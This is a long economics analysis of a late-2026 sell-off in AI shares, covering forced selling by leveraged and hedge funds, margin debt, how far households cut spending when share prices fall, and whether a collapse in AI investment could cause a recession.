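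Some funds protect themselves by limiting withdrawals. According to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, the Federal Reserve's November report found that business development companies, which lend mostly to smaller firms, were still limiting withdrawals while more money left them than came in. The limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans quickly, but a client who needs cash may sell shares instead.

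Option dealers can deepen a fall or soften it. A dealer who has sold put options loses money when the share price falls. To offset the loss on puts covering a million shares, the dealer might sell 500,000 shares short. As the price drops, each further dollar of decline costs the dealer more, so the dealer may need to short another 150,000. If clients have instead sold puts to the dealer, the dealer buys shares as the price drops.

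Ni, Pearson and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Option Trading Have a Pervasive Impact on Underlying Stock Prices?* that shares swing more when dealers' positions force them to trade in the direction of price moves, and less when dealers have to trade against those moves. It isn't clear which kind of position was larger in November 2026. Frightened investors buy puts, but Goldman Sachs' traders were suggesting that clients sell them because high volatility had made them expensive.

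### How one sale leads to another

Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen described how forced selling can deepen a fall in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009). Professional traders keep markets working by buying when others want to sell, partly with borrowed money. If they lose money, they can't borrow as much and have to sell, which lowers prices and adds to their losses. Lenders can make this worse by requiring traders to put up more of their own money as prices fall. Lenders often can't tell whether a price fell because of bad news or because there were too few buyers, so they assume the asset has become riskier.

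A bit of arithmetic shows how much depends on the strength of this loop. Suppose bad news lowers prices by 5 percent, and each 1 percent fall forces sales that lower prices by another k percent. The total fall is

5 + 5k + 5k² + … = 5 / (1 − k)

If k is 0.2, the total fall is about 6 percent. If k is 0.5, it is 10 percent, and as k approaches 1 the total grows without limit in this simple sum. In practice k can change abruptly. Few people with the loan described earlier get a margin call after a 20 percent fall, but all of them do after a 34 percent fall. This is one reason Brunnermeier and Pedersen think a small extra loss can sometimes make buyers disappear.

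How much forced selling deepens a fall depends on how far each dollar of selling moves prices. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen, in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021), estimate that selling one dollar of shares and moving the money into bonds lowers the market's total value by about five dollars. Traditional models predict a drop of a few cents, because they assume bargain hunters buy as soon as shares become slightly cheap.

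Gabaix and Koijen's explanation is that few bargain hunters are free to act. In a simple example, funds own all the shares, worth $80 billion, and $20 billion in bonds, and must keep 80 percent of their assets in shares. When savers withdraw $1 billion, the funds try to sell $0.8 billion of shares, but nobody else is there to buy them, so the funds pay savers out of their bonds. That leaves $19 billion of bonds, and the funds meet the 80 percent rule again only once the shares have fallen to $76 billion. The attempt to sell $0.8 billion of shares therefore lowers their value by $4 billion.

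Real markets have more flexible buyers than this, and the five-dollar estimate is disputed. To measure the effect of selling, Gabaix and Koijen looked for unusual trades by large groups of investors after removing influences that affect everyone. If some of those investors sold because they knew something, the method would attribute to their sales a fall that the news caused. Hartzmark and Solomon (2022) avoided much of this problem in *Predictable Price Pressure* by studying the days when companies pay dividends, because investors know about these payments weeks in advance and often reinvest them. They estimated that each dollar moves the market's value by $1.50 to $2.30, which is far less than five dollars but still many times the traditional prediction.

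Even the higher estimate suggests that leveraged funds caused only a small part of the fall on 5 November. If each dollar sold erased five dollars of value, their $57 billion of sales would have erased $285 billion, or about 12 percent of the $2.3 trillion that the Nasdaq-100 lost. Hartzmark and Solomon's range gives 4 to 6 percent. These figures are rough because both studies concern the whole market, while the funds' sales were probably concentrated in technology shares. A rush of sales in the final hour could also briefly have a larger effect.

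### What hedge funds did in 2000 and 2008

The best evidence of large-scale forced selling comes from the financial crisis. Itzhak Ben-David, Francesco Franzoni and Rabih Moussawi, in *Hedge Fund Stock Trading in the Financial Crisis of 2007–2009* (2012), used the quarterly lists of holdings that large American managers must file. They found that hedge funds sold about 29 percent of their shares in the second half of 2008, mainly because of investor withdrawals and pressure from lenders. Mutual funds sold much less.

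The funds mostly sold shares that were volatile and easy to trade. A manager who needs cash would have reason to sell these, because volatile shares tie up the most collateral and easily traded ones lose the least value in a hurried sale. A manager who merely expected a recession might also have sold volatile shares, so client withdrawals are stronger evidence that the selling was forced. When returns were poor, hedge-fund clients withdrew money about three times as intensely as mutual-fund clients did. Many hedge-fund clients were institutions, which watch their managers closely.

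The technology bubble was different. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel studied the holdings of 53 hedge-fund managers from 1998 to 2000. The managers' portfolios were weighted more heavily toward technology shares than the market as a whole, even though many of them must have thought the prices absurd. Their exposure peaked in September 1999, about six months before the market did. They also tended to reduce their holdings of a share before its price collapsed and move into others that were still rising.

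This was mostly a choice, though fear of withdrawals helps explain why they bought such shares at all. Julian Robertson's Tiger fund refused to buy them, fell behind and lost clients. Robertson announced its closure in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked. Withdrawals can therefore force a fund out of a correct bet against a bubble as well as a losing bet on one.

The filings used in both studies leave out short positions, so they don't show a fund's overall market exposure. Still, the studies together suggest that hedge funds' early sales are often voluntary, while sales late in a crisis are more likely to be forced.

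### How much had investors borrowed by autumn 2026?

Margin debt was very high when the fall began. In August, *The money investors borrow to trade in the U.S. stock market* (Wong and Mulvey, 2026) put it at a record of more than $1.5 trillion, 50 percent above a year earlier. By the end of September it had slipped to $1.48 trillion, according to *U.S. Margin Debt Growth Slows to 31.4% but Stays Near Record* (EconoTimes, 2026). That was still 31 percent more than a year before, while the S&P 500 had risen by less than 20 percent over the same year. A blog post, *Wall Street is loaded up on margin debt* (Mark, 2026), gives $1.448 trillion for October.

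Margin debt is only about 2 percent of the value of American shares, by a rough estimate, but that average doesn't show how much the heaviest borrowers owe. The figures come from *Margin Statistics*, in which FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, adds up what customers owe on the last business day of each month. FINRA doesn't report how close any customer is to a margin call or which shares they own. A month-end count can also miss a short crisis. Margin debt fell 9 percent between January and April 2025, about as much as share prices, and the figures don't show the market's much deeper low in early April.

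FINRA usually publishes margin debt figures in the third week of the following month. So nobody outside the brokers will know until later in December how much margin debt fell in November 2026, when Nvidia lost almost a quarter of its value in a week.

Two reports on hedge-fund leverage seem to contradict each other. According to 第一财经's summary, the Federal Reserve reported in November that leverage was the highest since its data began in 2013. Ten days later, Goldman Sachs' traders said it was at a five-year low.

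The Federal Reserve's November record and the account from Goldman's traders can both be right. The Federal Reserve's figures arrive late. The hedge-fund data in its *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, published in May 2026, ended in the third quarter of 2025. With a similar delay, the November record would describe early 2026, before the funds started to cut back. It also covers large borrowed positions in government bonds and interest-rate contracts, and a small number of funds account for much of the total. Goldman's traders were describing a more recent period, and their comments were mainly about shares. The Federal Reserve's record is therefore a reason to worry about bonds at least as much as about AI shares.

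Leverage figures for funds that mainly trade shares can be gross or net. Gross leverage is the value of the shares a fund owns plus the value of those it has sold short, as a percentage of its clients' money. Net leverage subtracts the shares sold short instead of adding them. A fund with $100 of clients' money that owns $125 of shares and is short $83 has gross leverage of 208 percent and net leverage of 42 percent. Gross leverage shows how much the fund might have to trade quickly, while net leverage shows roughly how much it would lose if all shares fell together.

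On 5 November, net leverage at American funds of this kind fell 5 percentage points to 42 percent, according to Morgan Stanley data in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*. It was the fifth-largest one-day drop since 2010. Falling prices can lower net leverage without any trades, but not by this much. If the shares a fund owned and those it had sold short all fell 5 percent, its net leverage would go from 47 percent to about 46. The funds must have caused most of the remaining drop by selling shares or adding to their short positions, unless the shares they owned did far worse than those they had sold short.

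Gross leverage among Goldman's American clients also fell 8.7 points to 207.5 percent in the week ending 6 November, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman U.S. Long-Short Clients Cut Leverage as Tech Leads Net Selling* (2026).

Hedge funds had started selling much earlier, though. Between the end of June and early November, they actively cut 10.7 percent of their June positions, the largest reduction in at least ten years. In the five trading days from 8 to 14 October, Goldman's clients sold all the AI shares they had added, on balance, since the start of 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March*. The S&P 500 was still close to its peak. Their selling looks more like that of managers in 1999 than in 2008.

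October's losses probably forced some of these sales. Funds that pick shares by research lost 3.5 percent that month, and funds that trade by computer lost 3.6 percent. It was the first month since Goldman's records began in 2016 in which both lost more than 3 percent. Funds focused on Asia lost 9.4 percent. Losses of that size can breach a fund's internal limits, but the banks' figures don't distinguish managers who had to sell from those who chose to.

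The funds also still held AI shares, which made up 32 percent of their total exposure in early November, according to EconoTimes. That was a smaller proportion than in the market as a whole.

### What can stop the loop

Forced selling stops when the sellers have repaid enough debt or when investors who don't depend on borrowed money buy the shares. By late November, debt repayment was well under way in the United States. Goldman estimated from its models that trend-following funds had already done much of their selling there. They had gone from owning shares to a net short position of $19 billion, and would have to buy shares back if prices kept rising.

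Hedge funds started buying again in the week to 26 November, according to *Hedge Funds Return to Buying U.S. Stocks for the First Time* (2026). They mostly bought index products, and many kept their bets against exchange-traded funds, so their return was cautious.

Longer-term investors kept putting money into shares while hedge funds withdrew, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity exposure for fifth week as inflows hit $150bn*. Randall's *ETF market surges past $15 trillion in a selloff-driven week* (2026) reported that exchange-traded funds took in $33.9 billion in the week ending 20 November, the worst week of the autumn. Some of that money went into defensive holdings, so the inflow doesn't show that people were buying the dip, but it does rule out a general run on these funds.

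Retirement funds that keep a fixed mix of shares and bonds automatically buy shares after a fall. The formula for leveraged funds also works for them. For a fund that keeps 60 percent in shares and 40 percent in bonds, L = 0.6, so L − 1 is negative and the formula gives a purchase instead of a sale. With $10 billion in assets and steady bond prices, the fund would buy $120 million of shares after a 5 percent drop in share prices.

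That's small beside a twofold fund's $1 billion sale, but retirement funds hold far more money. American target-date funds held more than $4 trillion at the end of 2024. If they kept 70 percent of it in shares, a 5 percent fall would lead them to buy about $42 billion, not far short of what leveraged funds had to sell on 5 November. Target-date funds spread their purchases over days and across shares from many countries, so they can't cancel a rush of sales in the last half hour of trading. But Parker, Schoar and Sun (2023), in *Retail Financial Innovation and Stock Market Dynamics*, found signs that this kind of steady trading against the market dampens its swings.

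Lenders can also force investors to sell by calling in loans or asking for more collateral. Banks' capital was near a record high in the Federal Reserve's November report, so they had less reason than in 2008 to call in loans to protect themselves. But lending to hedge funds, partly for AI positions, had helped lift the largest banks' revenue from share trading to record levels by October, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund demand for leverage drives Wall Street equities revenue*. A bank that earns a lot from these loans may be slow to ask for more collateral while prices are rising, and then have to ask for a lot at once when they fall. Trading halts can give borrowers a little time to find the cash, but they don't reduce what borrowers owe.

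Small AI companies get the least help from these steady buyers. Target-date funds put most of their money into the largest companies, so hardly any goes to a firm like CoreWeave, even if many of its shareholders have to sell on the same day.

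## How much do households cut their spending when shares fall?

A lasting 30 percent fall in share prices would probably lower American households' yearly spending by $180 billion to $540 billion, or roughly 1 to 2.5 percent. The range is wide because economists disagree about whether people cut their yearly spending by one cent or three cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lose. One forecasting firm estimates five cents. Households that own no shares may also cut back because they fear losing their jobs, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

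When shares rise, their owners feel they can afford more over their lifetimes. They can also borrow more easily and see less need to save for emergencies, as Bigot and Espic (2026) explain in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, written for France's central bank. A fall in prices reverses these effects. A 60-year-old couple whose retirement account drops from $800,000 to $600,000 might keep all their shares but put off buying a new kitchen.

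### Why the effect is hard to measure

Share prices and household spending both react to news about the economy. Suppose share prices fall 20 percent and spending falls 1 percent in the same quarter. Shareholders may have spent less because they had become poorer. Or large companies may have announced layoffs, and investors sold because they expected lower profits while workers saved because they expected to lose their jobs. In that case, spending would have fallen even if no household had owned shares.

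Estimates can also understate how much a crash reduces spending, because central banks often cut interest rates afterward, which supports spending and offsets part of the fall.

Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, got round the problem by comparing American counties with different amounts of stock wealth. In simplified form, they estimated

change in a county's total pay = β × (county's stock wealth / county's yearly pay) × change in national share prices + county effect + date effect

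The date effect accounts for anything that affects the whole country at once, such as a recession scare or a cut in interest rates. Suppose households in one county own shares worth four times the county's yearly pay, and households in another own shares worth twice theirs. A 10 percent fall in the market costs the first county 40 percent of a year's pay and the second 20 percent. If shops and restaurants then lose more jobs in the first county, its larger loss of wealth is a likely reason.

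A rise in stock wealth increased jobs and pay in industries that sell mainly to local people, but had no effect in industries that sell to the whole country, such as most manufacturing. If counties with many shareholders simply did better in good times, their factories should have hired more too.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues observed jobs and pay rather than spending, so they used a model of how local spending turns into wages to estimate that households spend 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth. The model also implies that, unless the central bank acts to offset it, a 20 percent rise in share prices increases the country's total pay by at least 1.7 percent and hours worked by at least 0.7 percent after two years. If falls work the same way as rises, a 30 percent fall would cut total pay by about 2.5 percent and hours by about 1 percent.

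Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi (2020), in *Stock Market Returns and Consumption*, used Swedish household records, which list the shares each family owned, to compare families whose shares did well with families whose shares did badly in the same year. A family's own trading could distort that comparison, for instance if it sold shares in spring to pay for a car, so they predicted each family's gain from the shares it had owned in earlier years. If one family had owned Ericsson and its neighbour Volvo, the difference between their predicted gains depends only on how those two shares performed.

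Households in the poorer half by wealth changed their spending by 23 percent of any gain or loss on shares they still held. For the richest 30 percent, the figure was about 3 percent. So after a $1,000 loss on shares, a household in the poorer half would spend about $230 less, and one in the richest 30 percent about $30 less.

That difference matters a lot to the people concerned but hardly affects the national total, because the poorer half own so few shares. In the United States they hold 1.1 percent of household shares and share funds, so a response of 23 cents would add only a quarter of a cent to the national average.

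The exact figures also deserve some caution, because Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi (2018) reported 13 percent for the poorer half and 5 percent for richer households in an earlier version of the same study. The figure for richer households matters most for the total, and in both versions it is reasonably close to the 3.2 cents from American counties.

Swedish households in every wealth group adjusted their spending more in response to dividends than to paper gains. Many AI companies pay small dividends or none, so a market fall tied to AI expectations would mostly reduce paper gains, which people are slower to spend.

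### The sum for a 30 percent fall

Economists usually predict the loss of spending by multiplying the value of the shares by the percentage fall and by the amount households cut their spending for each dollar lost. Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, does this for the whole American stock market, worth about $80 trillion. A 30 percent fall would destroy $24 trillion. If households cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, it would drop by $720 billion, a bit more than 2 percent of GDP (the value of everything the country produces in a year).

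But American households don't own the whole market. Foreign investors own part of it, and their losses would mostly lower spending abroad. Insurers also own some, as do pension funds that owe their members a fixed amount regardless of share prices.

Households own roughly $60 trillion in shares. The Economist put their total wealth at nearly six times GDP in late 2025. *A Stock Market Crash* (Baker, 2026) equates the $80 trillion stock market with roughly 250 percent of GDP, which implies GDP of about $32 trillion and household wealth of somewhat under $190 trillion. Econbrowser estimates that shares and mutual funds make up 31 percent of household wealth, or a bit less than $60 trillion. That figure includes some bond funds but probably leaves out most workplace retirement accounts, so rounding it to $60 trillion is reasonable.

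On that basis, a 30 percent fall would cost households $18 trillion. If they cut spending by 3 cents a year for each dollar lost, they would spend $540 billion less a year, a quarter less than Baker's figure. Econbrowser gives total consumer spending as about $22.5 trillion a year, so the cut would be 2.4 percent of the total.

### One cent, three or five?

Baker used 3 cents because it is the conventional estimate. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, argued in November 2026 that the response since the pandemic has been only about 1 cent. According to Baker, Furman's evidence is that consumption isn't an especially large share of GDP now, even though stock wealth has grown hugely in five years.

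Household shares have gained a bit over 40 percent after inflation in the current boom, or about $17 trillion if they are now worth $60 trillion. If households spend an extra 3 cents a year for each dollar gained, that should have added about $510 billion a year to spending, or 1.6 percent of GDP. At 1 cent, it would have added $170 billion, which would be hard to spot in national figures. This partly supports Furman's point, but tariffs and high interest rates may also have held spending down and could hide a good part of a 3-cent effect.

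Baker replies that the missing money may have gone into houses. The national accounts treat a home purchase as investment and measure the owner's housing consumption by the rent the home would fetch. Since the pandemic, the cost of buying has risen about 20 percent more than rents. If owners think of that extra cost as spending, they feel they are consuming more than the official figures show. The rent that statisticians assign to owners was $2,652 billion at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. Twenty percent of that is $530 billion, enough to fill the gap.

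Baker calls this story speculative, and the $530 billion estimate is probably too high. It assumes that every owner pays 20 percent more, but someone who bought in 2015 is still making payments based on the 2015 price. The Economist noted that few people want to give up the low-rate mortgages they took out around 2021, so many owners haven't moved. Their taxes and insurance may have gone up, but their mortgage payments usually haven't. If Baker is right, a share crash would also do much of its damage in the market for expensive houses, where eager buyers would disappear, and less in shops.

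An earlier study written for the Federal Reserve supports Furman's low figure. *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending* (Beach, Gamber and Moran, 2025) related national spending to income and wealth since 1964, and estimated that Americans spent 3.3 cents per dollar of wealth before 2012 and 2.7 cents afterwards. Econbrowser, citing the same study, gives 2.6 cents for 2019.

The estimate of 2.6 or 2.7 cents per dollar covers all household wealth, including homes, though people often quote it as if it applied to shares. For shares alone, Beach and colleagues found a response only slightly above 1 cent, compared with about 5 cents for housing. Econbrowser calculated that a $3 trillion loss on shares would lower spending by $80 billion, but using the estimate for shares alone gives a little over $30 billion. The consulting firm RSM (2026) used estimates for shares from the same study and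 put the effect at $8 billion per trillion dollars, or 0.8 cents per dollar.

Beach and colleagues explain the decline by who owns the wealth. They estimate that the top fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents per dollar of wealth and everyone else 7.5 cents. The national average is therefore

average response = (top fifth's share of wealth × 0.8) + (everyone else's share × 7.5)

The top fifth's share of wealth rose by about 10 percentage points between 1989 and 2024. That lowers the average by 0.1 × 6.7, or about 0.7 cents, roughly the observed decline.

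This explanation fits the numbers well, but the method is weaker than the county comparison. It relies on national totals over time, so news that moves shares and spending together can still distort the result. It is also not fully independent of Furman's argument, because both start from the observation that Americans have spent less than the past relationship between wealth and spending would imply. Spending was about 4.5 percent below that level between 2012 and 2019, and it stayed low during and after the pandemic.

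Some forecasters think the response has grown instead. Ma (2025), in *It's getting harder to separate the stock market from the economy*, reported that Bernard Yaros of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics put his estimate at 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010. He expects it to rise further as the population ages, because retirees live partly off their savings. Digital media also bring people market news faster than before.

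Ma gives the Oxford estimate in two inconsistent forms, that a 1 percent rise in stock wealth raises spending by 0.05 percent and that a $1 rise raises it by 5 cents. They would match only if stock wealth equaled a year's spending, but stock wealth is $60 trillion and annual spending is $22.5 trillion. At those levels, the percentage version works out to just under 2 cents per dollar.

Yaros probably meant 5 cents. He estimated that a year of gains in technology shares would add nearly $250 billion to spending, which is 5 cents per dollar on $5 trillion of gains. JPMorgan's analysts, whom Ma also quotes, put households' gains from 30 AI shares at more than $5 trillion over the same period but expected only $180 billion of extra spending, about 3.5 cents per dollar. Ageing is a reason to expect a larger response, but its effect is slow, so it's hard to see how it could have more than doubled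 the response in 15 years, especially while total spending was weaker than the older models predicted.

Bigot and Espic estimate that rising household wealth accounted for around half of the 2.1 percent growth in American consumption in 2025. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, similarly estimated that wealth, including housing, added a full percentage point to spending growth in 2024 (Dolan, 2025). Goldman Sachs expected a smaller effect of 0.3 percentage points on annualised consumption growth in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Economist. Bigot and Espic fitted their model to data from 1990 to 2019, so if spending has become less responsive to wealth since the pandemic, as Furman believes, their estimate for 2025 is too high.

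Bigot and Espic also find that American spending has become more sensitive to the markets, as do Mitra and Rapach. These findings can be consistent with those of Beach and colleagues, because people can cut spending less for each dollar of wealth they lose and still cut it more for a given percentage fall if they own many more dollars of shares. The Economist put stock wealth, relative to GDP, 50 percent above its 2000 level. If the response per dollar had dropped by about a fifth since then, a 10 percent fall in shares would still lower spending by roughly 20 percent more than it used to. If the response had dropped from 3 cents to 1, the same fall would lower spending by only half as much as before.

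The 3.2-cent estimate from American counties is still the best designed for shares, but its data predate the pandemic. The evidence for 1 cent is newer but cruder. A figure between the two seems most likely, and 5 cents has the least evidence to support it.

### Larger and smaller falls

Mitra and Rapach, economists at the Atlanta Fed, examined what would happen if the S&P 500 fell by 25, 35 or 50 percent. They combined data on household wealth, how much of it is in shares, and how much people change their spending for each extra dollar of stock wealth. They concluded that the fall in consumption would be large by historical standards and would matter for the business cycle.

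The table gives simpler calculations for the same three falls and for a fall of 30 percent. It assumes that households own $60 trillion of shares, that these shares all fall as much as the index, and that households spend $22.5 trillion a year. The percentages show the cut relative to that yearly spending.

| Fall in shares | Loss to households | Cut at 1 cent | Cut at 3 cents | Cut at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
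| 25% | $15 trillion | $150 billion (0.7%) | $450 billion (2.0%) | $750 billion (3.3%) |
| 30% | $18 trillion | $180 billion (0.8%) | $540 billion (2.4%) | $900 billion (4.0%) |
| 35% | $21 trillion | $210 billion (0.9%) | $630 billion (2.8%) | $1,050 billion (4.7%) |
| 50% | $30 trillion | $300 billion (1.3%) | $900 billion (4.0%) | $1,500 billion (6.7%) |

Suppose households spread the cut over two years and would otherwise have raised their spending by 2.1 percent a year, as in 2025. After a 30 percent fall in shares, a cut of 3 cents for each dollar lost would lower spending growth by about 1.2 percentage points a year, to less than half its 2025 rate. At 5 cents, spending would hardly grow for two years. At 1 cent, growth would slow by only about 0.4 points a year, which few people would notice. These estimates leave out job losses caused by shareholders spending less and any drop in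 business investment.

The falls of autumn 2026 were much smaller. At the November low, the S&P 500's 12 percent loss would have cost households about $7 trillion. If prices had stayed there, yearly spending would have fallen by $70 billion at 1 cent for each dollar lost, or a bit over $200 billion at 3 cents. By 4 December the market had recovered about two fifths of that loss. In Marketplace's *How a falling stock market could dent consumer spending* (2026), Jeffrey Korzenik, chief economist at the bank Fifth Third, said only a serious decline would have a big impact on spending.

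The direct effect should be weaker in Europe. Shares made up nearly 40 percent of gross household wealth in the United States in 2025 and only 15 percent in France, according to Bigot and Espic. Much of the French figure also consists of stakes in unlisted businesses, whose value doesn't fluctuate with the stock market.

### How long the cut takes

Most people don't change their spending the week after a crash. They may not look at their account for months, and they may wait to see whether prices recover. In the newsletter econjared, Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, puts the spending response at 3 to 4 cents for each dollar change in wealth, but stresses that it builds up over several years. S&P 500 companies gained more than $15 trillion in value over the year to August 2026. Bernstein calculates that, at 3.5 cents on the dollar, this gain would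 eventually add over $500 billion to spending.

A short crash may have very little effect on spending. If households spread their cut evenly over two years and share prices recovered after six months, they would have made only a quarter of the cut by then. In 2020, shares fell and recovered in about six months.

Households may also cut their spending less when they haven't yet spent their earlier gains. Even at its low on 20 November 2026, the S&P 500 was higher than in mid-October 2025, so a household whose budget was still based on 2025 share prices had no new loss to adjust to.

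Bigot and Espic warn, however, that a sharp reversal could quickly reduce consumption, particularly if banks lend less and households lose confidence at the same time. Yaros's point about digital media also suggests that the delay may be getting shorter, since the two-year effects in the county study come from a time when fewer people checked their portfolios on their phones.

### The test of 2022

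The value of Americans' stock holdings fell by a quarter relative to GDP in 2022, according to The Economist. Consumption growth slowed towards the end of the year but stayed positive, and soon picked up again.

At the time, Bloomberg used the 3 cents from the Swedish study to estimate that five months of falling shares would cut spending by about $300 billion, only 1.6 percent of Americans' disposable income. That cut was relative to what people would have spent if shares had held steady. Nobody knows how fast spending would have grown in 2022 in that case, so its continued growth doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

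In May 2022, Furman told Fortune (2022) that households also had about $2.3 trillion of extra savings from the pandemic, more than seven times the predicted cut in spending. The people with these savings didn't always own shares, but the money must have helped shops and restaurants through the year.

The dot-com crash supports the same conclusion, since American consumer spending grew in each year from 2000 to 2002 while shares lost almost half their value. House prices were rising and the Federal Reserve was cutting interest rates, so this episode doesn't isolate the effect of falling shares either. Both episodes are evidence that spending doesn't always shrink when shares fall by a quarter or more, but they don't establish whether households cut spending by 1 cent or 3 cents for each dollar lost.

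Households had less to fall back on in 2026. Bernstein described little hiring or firing, high inflation, and pressure on the wages of low and middle earners. The May commentary *An important risk the stock market isn't entertaining* (2026) also warned that pay was growing more slowly after inflation and that weak hiring left little margin for error. When hiring is weak, a worker who loses a job may take a long time to find another.

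### Does spending depend on the rich?

The richest Americans account for a large share of the country's spending, but estimates of that share differ widely. Ma cites research by Moody's that the top 10 percent of earners accounted for half of all consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, a record. J.P. Morgan puts the share of the top 20 percent at nearly 40 percent. These figures can't both be right for the same kind of spending, because the top fifth includes the top tenth. The gap may come from the data, since surveys that ask people what they bought tend to miss some of what the rich spend, and estimates that subtract saving from income can be wrong if they misjudge how much the rich save.

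The total cut in spending after a crash doesn't depend on which figure is right. The wealthiest tenth hold about 87 percent of household shares, so a 30 percent fall would cost them nearly $16 trillion, and at 3 cents on the dollar they would spend $470 billion less. If they make half of all purchases, that is a cut of about 4 percent in their own budgets. If they make a quarter, it is about 8 percent. (The wealthiest tenth and the top tenth of earners aren't exactly the same people, so this is only approximate.)

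Recent growth in spending seems to have come mostly from the well-off. *Tracking the K‑Shaped Economy*, a 2026 discussion paper from the New York Fed, found that households earning more than $125,000 a year drove the growth in retail spending since 2023. Moody's figures in Fortune (2026) show that since the pandemic, spending has grown by 8.3 percent for the top fifth and 4.5 percent for everyone else, barely ahead of inflation at 3.9 percent. These must be yearly rates, since prices rose far more than 3.9 percent over the whole period.

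In EconoFact's *The Economy and the Tenuously Resilient Consumer* (2026), Zandi called this growth fragile because it relies on a small group of people who in turn rely on a narrow group of AI shares. Klein (2025), who writes the economics newsletter The Overshoot, argued in October that such fears were misplaced, because richer consumers were contributing no more than in earlier periods and Americans at all income levels were in their best financial shape in decades.

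High earners may be spending more because their pay has gone up. Zandi's worry holds only if they also react strongly to share prices. Beach and colleagues' estimate of 0.8 cents for the top fifth suggests they hardly react, while the Swedish estimate of 3 cents for the richest 30 percent suggests they react somewhat. Because the rich own nearly all the assets that would fall, this disagreement accounts for most of the uncertainty in the national total.

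### People who own no shares

When shareholders eat out less, the waiters who lose shifts may own no shares. The county study captures these losses because it measures jobs in local industries. But people can also cut their spending before anyone has lost a job.

The economist Christina Romer studied household spending after the 1929 crash in *The Great Crash and the Onset of the Great Depression* (1990). A small minority of American households owned shares in 1929, yet spending on cars and other durable goods dropped sharply in the months after the crash. Spending on perishable goods, such as food, rose slightly.

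Romer argues that the crash made people unsure of their future income. Someone who may lose their job next year has good reason to put off buying a car, because a car is expensive and hard to resell without a loss, and the old one will usually last another year. They still have to eat, and might even spend a little more on small things with the money saved. If people had only felt poorer, they would probably have cut back a bit on everything.

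Romer also found that professional forecasters became less certain after the crash, and that before the Second World War, large swings in share prices tended to go with lower production of durable goods. This evidence is indirect, because nobody surveyed ordinary consumers in 1929, but it suggests that large swings can reduce spending even if prices end up close to where they began. Cents-per-dollar calculations leave out this effect.

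Americans became less gloomy in November 2026 while AI shares fell. onvista's *USA* (2026) reported that the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment rose 3.5 points that month to 51.5. Joanne Hsu, who directs the survey, said that cheaper petrol had improved the finances of people with little wealth and, to a lesser extent, those in the middle. More respondents also mentioned a possible AI bubble.

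*Consumers Are Now Worried About an AI Bubble, Michigan Survey Says* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that sentiment rose in the first November reading for almost everyone except the households with the most stock. Interviews for that reading ended before the sell-off of 5 November. The final reading came out on the morning of 20 November, so it can't reflect that day's fall and probably doesn't reflect most of that week's losses.

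The November rise in consumer sentiment started from a very low level. The Michigan index had hit a record low of 44.8 in May, according to Morningstar's *Consumer Sentiment Drops, per Michigan Survey* (2026), and was still at 46.3 in early October. Sentiment is also a poor guide to spending. Consumers kept spending in early May, when sentiment was at a record low and the S&P 500 was at a record high.

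Survey questions about jobs may be more informative than the overall index. In November 2025, while AI shares were still booming, Americans' expectations for employment over the next year were the lowest since 1980, and Fortune (2025) reported that fear of losing work to AI had spread even to people with high incomes. Workers who think AI will replace them might feel safer if AI progress stalled. They would not feel safer if only profits disappointed, because the systems would keep improving while employers short of money looked for costs to cut. If Romer's account applies, these workers would first put off buying cars and appliances, whether or not they own shares.

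## Would a collapse in AI investment cause a recession?

A collapse in AI investment would slow the American economy but probably wouldn't cause a recession by itself, because much of the money buys chips and servers from abroad. A recession becomes much more likely if share prices also fall deeply and households spend less, all within a year. (Economists usually define a recession as a fall in output, jobs and incomes across most of the economy that lasts more than a few months.) Taiwan and South Korea, which make much of the equipment, are more exposed to a cut in AI investment alone.

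### From share prices to cancelled orders

A company can pay for a data centre by selling new shares, borrowing, or using its profits. A fall in its share price immediately makes selling shares more expensive. A firm worth $10 billion can raise $1 billion by issuing new shares equal to 10 percent of the existing ones. If its price halves, it has to issue 20 percent, so its owners give up more of the company to raise the same amount. Lenders tend to charge more too, because a smaller cushion of shareholders' money protects them from losses. Microsoft and Alphabet can pay for a lot out of profits, but their managers may also decide that AI will earn less than they had thought.

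Orders for computing equipment can fall sharply even while AI use is growing. If AI services need 100 units of computing this year and 150 next year, companies install 50 units. If use grows by only 20 percent the year after, they need 30 more, so orders drop by 40 percent. Economists call this the accelerator effect. Replacement purchases soften it, since chips go out of date within several years. By contrast, telecom companies after 2000 had no need to replace their new fibre-optic cables, which would last for decades.

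Some industries would probably lose jobs faster than others. A half-built data centre is usually worth finishing, so construction workers would lose their jobs gradually, as they finished one site and couldn't find work on another. Makers of chips and power equipment could work through existing orders for a while. Start-ups that depend on investors' money might have to lay off software staff within months.

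The autumn fall in shares hadn't visibly reduced equipment orders by October 2026. American imports of capital goods rose that month, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). But new 15 percent tariffs on polysilicon products were due on 4 December, which gave companies a reason to import early. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) linked the summer's surge in equipment imports to that deadline.

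### How large is the build-out?

*After the AI Bubble Crashes* (Baker, 2026) puts American AI investment at close to $1 trillion a year, or roughly 3 percent of GDP. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to grow, with the United States spending more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). That would be about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, more than the country spent on building its railways, electricity grid or internet. Worldwide, private AI investment may exceed $2 trillion in 2026, according to 界面's *IMF：2026年全球AI投资规模或突破2万亿美元* (2026), a summary of the International Monetary Fund's annual report.

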